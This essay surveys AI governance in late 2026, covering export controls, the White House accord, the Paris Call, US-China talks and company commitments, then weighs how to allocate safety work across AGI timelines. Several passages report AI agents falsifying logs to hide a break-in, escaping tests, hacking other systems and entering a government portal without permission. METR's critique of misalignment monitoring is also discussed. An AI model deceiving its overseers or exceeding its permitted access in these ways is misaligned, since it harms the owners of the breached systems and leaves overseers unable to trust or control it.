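China proposed its own AI export controls on October 16, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology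 would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

These exemptions leave open the main ways Chinese AI spreads, which would be strange if Beijing planned to hoard a decisive technology. They also give Beijing a legal basis to close those routes later, which could be useful in trade negotiations as well as in an AI race.

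### Trump's autumn and the White House accord

On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. By November 19 he was telling foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

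In the middle of this, on September 29, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to say "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore covers present AI systems, and its safeguards have four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models don't break into other systems.
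- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both pass their audits even if one audit was much stricter than the other.

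The outside auditor is still an improvement on companies assessing only themselves. In another voluntary arrangement, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early versions of their models to test before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Neither agreement limits how fast companies build AI, and Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties. One would expect this from a president who thinks there is no second place, because a company can spend some money and effort on audits without losing its lead.

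### International declarations

International statements on AI have become more specific as AI has become more capable, but they haven't gained more signatures. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris in February 2025 in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Those words are easy to sign because almost any policy is compatible with them, but the United States and Britain refused.

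In September 2026, 20 countries made a more demanding statement at the United Nations. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that the statement cited AI systems that had got around test safeguards and entered real systems without permission. The countries asked UN members to explore the idea of an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could in principle support a limit on AI development, but the statement only asks members to explore the idea. It came on the same day as Trump's speech against a "globalist scheme".

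The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral), and four civil society groups. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Bessent and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting, but neither country signed.

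ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the commitments. Developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut the systems down. The evaluations will cover loss of control as well as misuse, and the signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in a common format. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to give whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers.

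A public record of comparable test results would be useful, since companies can now choose which dangers to describe and how. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he objected to nothing in the text, but that voluntary standards had not worked before and would not work without regulators to follow up.

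Later that month, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The same month, Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. According to Business Quarter, he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. This order makes sense if AI companies would otherwise move to the country with the weakest rules, but it also means delaying a British law until other countries agree on principles.

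### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most in an AI race, have agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said before their summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is".

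The channel responds to a real danger. In the break-in at Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters account in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. If an American company's agents broke into the systems of a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might reasonably think the United States had attacked. A quick and believable explanation through the channel could prevent a war, in an unchanged world or a transformed one.

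The practical details are still missing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

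The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump can approve these talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit that would lock in the American lead. A modest American lead may therefore make it easier to start talks but harder to agree on anything that requires significant concessions.

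Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more modest, saying that Xi called for better communication and coordination on AI risks. Even if the first account is right, no terms have been published, so the guardrails can't yet restrain anyone. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chips also continued.

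### What companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing suits an unchanged world in which one project is clearly close to AGI and everyone agrees on what AGI is. In late 2026, several companies are close together, they disagree about what AGI means, and each probably thinks it is the careful one. Under the charter, OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. It has kept competing with Anthropic and Google, and it is hard to imagine what would make it conclude that it had to stop.

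Companies now rely more on thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs specific safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and during development for models with "critical" capability. But it allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a less careful company can lead a more careful one to lower its standards.

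Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and it went public nine days later. The threshold led to a disclosure that investors and governments could read, but there was no sign of a slowdown.

Anthropic has also made real sacrifices by holding Mythos back from general release and giving METR enough access to criticise the company in detail. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

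METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. These weaknesses matter more than the conclusion that the risk was low, because if the models are safe due to their limited capability, that protection shrinks as they improve.

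OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to discuss a common limit on the pace of development, which would need a measure that everyone trusts. Kaplan's December article shows how hard this is, since pretraining loss misses much of what makes models more capable. A limit on training compute might miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they were trained with fewer than the 10^26 operations that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, uses to define a frontier model. An index of benchmark scores is closer to what people care about, but developers could train models to do badly on the tests or not submit their best models for testing.

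### Money and people for safety

Good figures for safety spending are scarce. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in 2024.

Canada is one of the governments most willing to sign safety declarations. It is investing $150 million in the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, Karadeglija reports, and almost eleven times as much, $1.6 billion, in the AI company Cohere, according to Global News.

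Trout explains why companies might spend heavily on some kinds of safety and very little on others. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so a company that fixes the problem gains an advantage over its rivals. Work to prevent a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a startup that needs to show investors rapid growth may not survive long enough to benefit from the work. Rivals can also copy the results of basic safety research without paying for it.

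As evidence, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question gave biased AI as an example of the problem, about as many wanted more priority overall, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that experts see catastrophic risks as especially neglected. The survey measures opinion rather than spending, so it isn't conclusive, but Trout's explanation fits Shlegeris's expectation that companies in a slow takeoff would work on the problems that appear in ordinary products.

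Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that governments require leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that the developers own together. The insurer could require minimum safeguards from all of them and pay for research that none would fund alone. It would be less useful against a disaster too large for any insurer to cover, and the requirement would bind foreign rivals only if their governments passed similar laws.

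### Whether warnings have led to limits

Cotton-Barratt and Ord predicted in 2014 that visible AI progress would raise public concern and lead to more effort to manage the danger. The public is already concerned, though AI has not yet changed the economy much. The table compares what governments and companies have done about the danger.

| Measure | Who takes part | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
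| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | None |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | Reporting of incidents, still undefined | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Independent testing and shared warnings | None |
| EU AI Act, new powers since August 2026 | Developers that sell general-purpose AI in the EU | Risk management and cooperation with regulators | Fines or restricted market access |

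Only the last of these is law. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers those tests. If they are right, the strongest law in force doesn't apply to the kind of testing in which the most dangerous systems would first appear.

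Companies now face more binding rules on how they test, document and sell AI, but none of these measures limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one. The measures also closely track what has already gone wrong. After agents hacked other companies, the White House accord mentioned hacking, the Paris Call mentioned loss of control, and the United States and China set up a channel for incidents. Players in the AI Futures Project's exercises behaved similarly. Learning from accidents in this way works well when the next one resembles the last and is small enough to survive.

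It is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained these enforcement powers more than five years later. Guterres's one-year timeline for a global framework would be very fast for diplomacy, but if AI keeps improving at twice its earlier rate, it will advance as much in that year as it used to in two.

Visible harm has led to strict limits on other technologies. Trout recalls that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 brought a public and regulatory backlash that slowed the industry's growth, and that Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Those governments could act alone because no country expected to dominate the world by producing more nuclear electricity. A president who believes that coming second in AI means losing would find it much harder to close American data centres for several years after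 an accident, unless China closed its own.

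## Dividing effort between the two accounts

Most people who want AI to go well are choosing a job, a research problem or a project to fund, not a national policy, and they have to choose before they know which world is coming. Waiting is a poor option because, as Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only blunt, hurried responses will be possible.

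### Probability times difference

The basic rule is to multiply the probability of each world by the difference the work would make in it. Suppose a donor thinks an unchanged world is 25% likely and a transformed one 75% likely. The donor expects safety researchers to put in 100 years of work before AGI arrives in the unchanged world and 1,000 in the transformed one. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, a reasonable guess is that each doubling of the work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one extra year is then roughly proportional to 1 divided by the total years of work. This gives 0.25 × 1/100 = 0.0025 for the unchanged world and 0.75 × 1/1,000 = 0.00075 for the transformed one, so an extra year is worth more than three times as much in the unchanged world, even though that world is less likely.

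The result reverses if the transformed world will get fewer than 300 years of work instead of 1,000. It also reverses if the unchanged world is less than about 9% likely, or if early work is less than 30% as useful there, perhaps because nobody can test it on powerful AI first.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied this rule to human-level AI arriving within 20 years (the early case) and in the 50 years after that (the late case), using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On the median estimates, the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one. Work on it was 1.5 times as well aimed, because the near future is easier to foresee, and the late case would eventually get 10 times as much work. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work on the early case 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the late case. But estimates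 of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 extra work on the late case is more valuable.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done today attracts more work. If research on each problem keeps growing in proportion to what already exists, a 1% increase now is still a 1% increase when people need the solution, however late that is. Work on the late case is then about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. Together, the models suggest aiming technical research at the early case and recruitment at the late one.

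The early period in that comparison ends in 2035. In 2015 almost everyone thought AGI would probably come after that, but Kokotajlo now expects it well before then. Anyone who ignored the early case in 2015 because it seemed unlikely would now have little time left to start working on it.

### Three paths to AGI

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that knowing which changes AI will bring first would be at least as useful for planning as knowing when AGI will arrive. Early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have for later problems. The paper sketches three possible paths.

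In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough, and AGI arrives in a world much like today's. In that case, Forethought would prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to arrange a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. It would leave most other problems until superintelligent AI could help with them.

On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI agents first drive growth in many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability, while many workers lose their jobs and governments struggle to keep up. Useful work now includes developing technical and legal rules for such agents and finding ways to stop a small elite from making all the important decisions.

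On the third path, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, judge what is true and make decisions together. Large-scale cooperation that is impossible today might become practical, so Forethought would prepare for ambitious agreements and rely less on present institutions. It would also look for ways to measure how trustworthy AI assistants are, because they could also mislead millions of users.

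The second and third paths both lead to a transformed world but call for different work. For example, a law on AI agents does little to make AI advisers honest. Someone preparing for a transformed world therefore still has to decide which path to prepare for.

There is still a good case for concentrating on the silent path. AI may improve too quickly for other large changes to happen first. If so, few people will be working on the problem, the stakes will be extremely high, and planners can predict the setting because they already live in it.

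Forethought replies that current AI already seems close to AI that could transform other parts of life, and that technology rarely advances in large jumps. Adoption can also be sudden once a product is good enough. The first point has held up only partly. A year later, AI has changed mathematics and computer security. But AI research has sped up while output has barely moved, which is closer to the silent path than the reply suggests.

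Forethought's answer to the argument from neglect is better. Only people alive before the first big change can prepare for it. Later changes will get more attention, and AI may do much of the work of preparing for them. Neglect is therefore a reason to work on whatever comes first, which would be superintelligence on the silent path but something else on the other two.

Forethought doesn't think it is clearly wrong to focus on the silent path, but worries that this path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that has already changed radically. That explanation is plausible. Ord similarly suspects that people who work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early AI and are betting on it. Both claims are hard to check because, as Forethought acknowledges, it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

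### Who can do more in which case

Forethought's note on short timelines sets probability aside and asks how much people could achieve if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2027 case is a fair stand-in for the unchanged world. (A late date doesn't guarantee a transformed one.)

In the 2027 case, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is higher, so there is more risk to remove. In the later cases, resources have more time to grow. The effective altruism movement, which includes many people concerned about AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

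The note also considers how good the future would be without an AI takeover, which people often leave out. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize control. Two researchers each estimated the chance of avoiding such a seizure and other catastrophes, and the chance that people with good enough values would later use their power well. By one researcher's estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. By the other's, it is worth 54% more. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

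These percentages are fragile. The two researchers' estimates of how good the future is likely to be in the 2027 case differ almost fivefold, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured short timelines. The result also depends heavily on guesses about whether the United States or China would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and how likely it is that a few people would end up controlling whichever country did.

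The advice about who should do what depends less on these numbers. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on the short case, where skilled people would be scarcer than money. Donors should give more weight to 2035, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. A slower takeoff might also let donors pay for AI researchers, which are much easier to add than human ones. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should give more weight to even later dates, since their work matters only if there is no AI takeover.

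The choice also depends on how likely each case is. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 case or one point in the 2035 case, and a future without a takeover is worth 1.4 times as much in the 2035 case. Working on the 2027 case then has the higher expected value if that case is more than 70% as likely as the 2035 case.

### Changing the order of events

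All these calculations treat the probabilities as fixed, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that the strategy people choose can change them. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and proposes leaving it by speeding up other uses of AI so that they arrive before superintelligence.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists the most promising uses, including forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation, treaty verification, computer security and automated safety research. People could collect the data these tools need, write tests that show developers what to improve, or persuade AI companies to set aside computing power for them.

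Speeding up a useful AI tool by a few months might be enough to matter. For example, if an AI inspector that rival governments trust would otherwise be ready three months after AI research became fully automated, a project that made it ready six months sooner would deliver it three months before that point, in time to support an agreement to slow down. A small group can start such a project alone, whereas slowing dangerous AI usually takes broad agreement. In 2025, Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanently ruined future) should already be doing this kind of work.

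Some of these tools could also speed up dangerous AI. According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), negotiation tools are far enough from core AI research to have little effect on its pace. They might attract investment to AI, but they would also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. Automated research is riskier, because methods for automating one field may help automate another. A system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably do much the same for experiments that make AI more capable. Automated safety research may therefore be the item on the list most likely to speed up dangerous AI, though it may also be the most valuable.

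The effort could also be wasted, because companies will build profitable tools anyway and new AI can make older work useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought answers that even a brief gain can matter if it comes at a crucial time, and recommends tools that the market neglects. Treaty verification seems a good choice because it has few paying customers and is unlikely to make AI more capable.

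A more basic objection is that nobody controls the order in which technologies arrive. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions such as the telephone. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical designs on the same day. They also list restrictions that failed, such as American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others.

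The historical examples are good evidence that people can't suppress a very useful technology for long, but much weaker evidence that nobody can bring one forward by a few months. Barnett and colleagues themselves estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. If two years can pass between a technology becoming possible and somebody building it, people have room to change the order in which technologies arrive, especially when AI research is speeding up.

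Getting the tools early wouldn't guarantee a good result. A small group could use coordination tools to gain and keep power, and a system that makes promises binding could also make threats binding. Leaders can also ignore good advice, as players did in one of the AI Futures Project's exercises.

### Plans for one world and plans for both

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plans that make sense only on certain timelines from investments that are useful on any of them. Its examples of such investments are technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. The same test can separate plans that make sense only in an unchanged world, or only in a transformed one, from investments that are useful in both.

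| Plan | Unchanged world | Transformed world |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause agreed by three leading companies | Might cover every project that matters | Leaves out too many developers |
| Laws on AI agents and help for displaced workers | Little use before AGI | Help people through years of upheaval |
| Security against theft of AI models | Protects a lead that could pay for safety work | Slows the spread of dangerous systems |
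| Verification of agreements | Lets rivals slow down at short notice | Helps many parties keep a lasting agreement |
| Outside testing | Provides evidence that the public can't see | Gives many developers a common standard |
| Ready-made emergency plans | Save time when there is almost none | Help with repeated accidents |

The last four plans are useful in both worlds but carry risks. Good security could help a project keep a decisive lead that nobody should have. Sarma and colleagues also note that money spent on preparation can't go to other problems, and that the threat of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any amount of spending. If AGI comes within a year or two, some of the institutions they recommend won't be ready.

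Emergency plans need little time, and people can practise them. Rich Girven describes 52 runs of RAND's crisis exercises, based on nine scenarios, which help identify the decisions and playbooks governments would need. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes a more ambitious plan, in which rival governments keep their present policies for now but prepare to switch to cooperating on verified defences when the danger becomes obvious. This avoids a political fight today, but it relies on AI to design and build those defences very quickly. That takes factories as well as software, so the plan suits a transformed world much better than an unchanged one.

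Plans also need a way to change as evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what would force a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects or automating more than half of AI research. They advise against automatic responses, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little. They would base safety rules on what AI can do in tests and adjust support for workers according to actual job losses, although governments would have to set up the support programmes years earlier.

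Slow projects can still be worthwhile even if AGI might arrive early. In Forethought's essay, Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He estimates a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The essay gives less support to plans that depend on who runs today's governments and AI companies, because these may be quite different by the 2030s.

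A plan that works in only one of the two worlds can be better than a plan that works in both. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a mistake. Suppose a specialised plan is worth 10 in an unchanged world and nothing in a transformed one, while a general plan is worth 4 in both. If the two worlds are equally likely, the specialised plan is worth 5 on average and the general one 4. Cotton-Barratt similarly leans towards separate efforts for early and late AI over a single strategy for both.

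Christiano warns about overfitting, where plans that each suit one simple situation may all fail in a messier world. This is a reason to doubt that the specialised plan is worth 10 in the unchanged world. If it keeps only half that value in a real version of that world, its average falls to 2.5 and the general plan is better. Adding another specialised plan for the transformed world won't help much if the real world matches neither picture.

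Late 2026 already looks like a mixture of the two worlds. AI research could become fully automated while the economy has barely changed and ten capable developers are close behind the leader. A pause agreed by three companies would then fail because the others would keep going, and a promise to regulate AI once unemployment rises would fail because unemployment would rise too late. Each plan could have worked in the world its designers had in mind.

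*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, which tests a policy against hundreds of possible futures to find where it fails. Even a few mixed cases would show the weakness of these two plans. An agreement with inspections and outside testing would be more likely to work in those cases, since new developers could join it and the testers could warn people before anyone lost a job.
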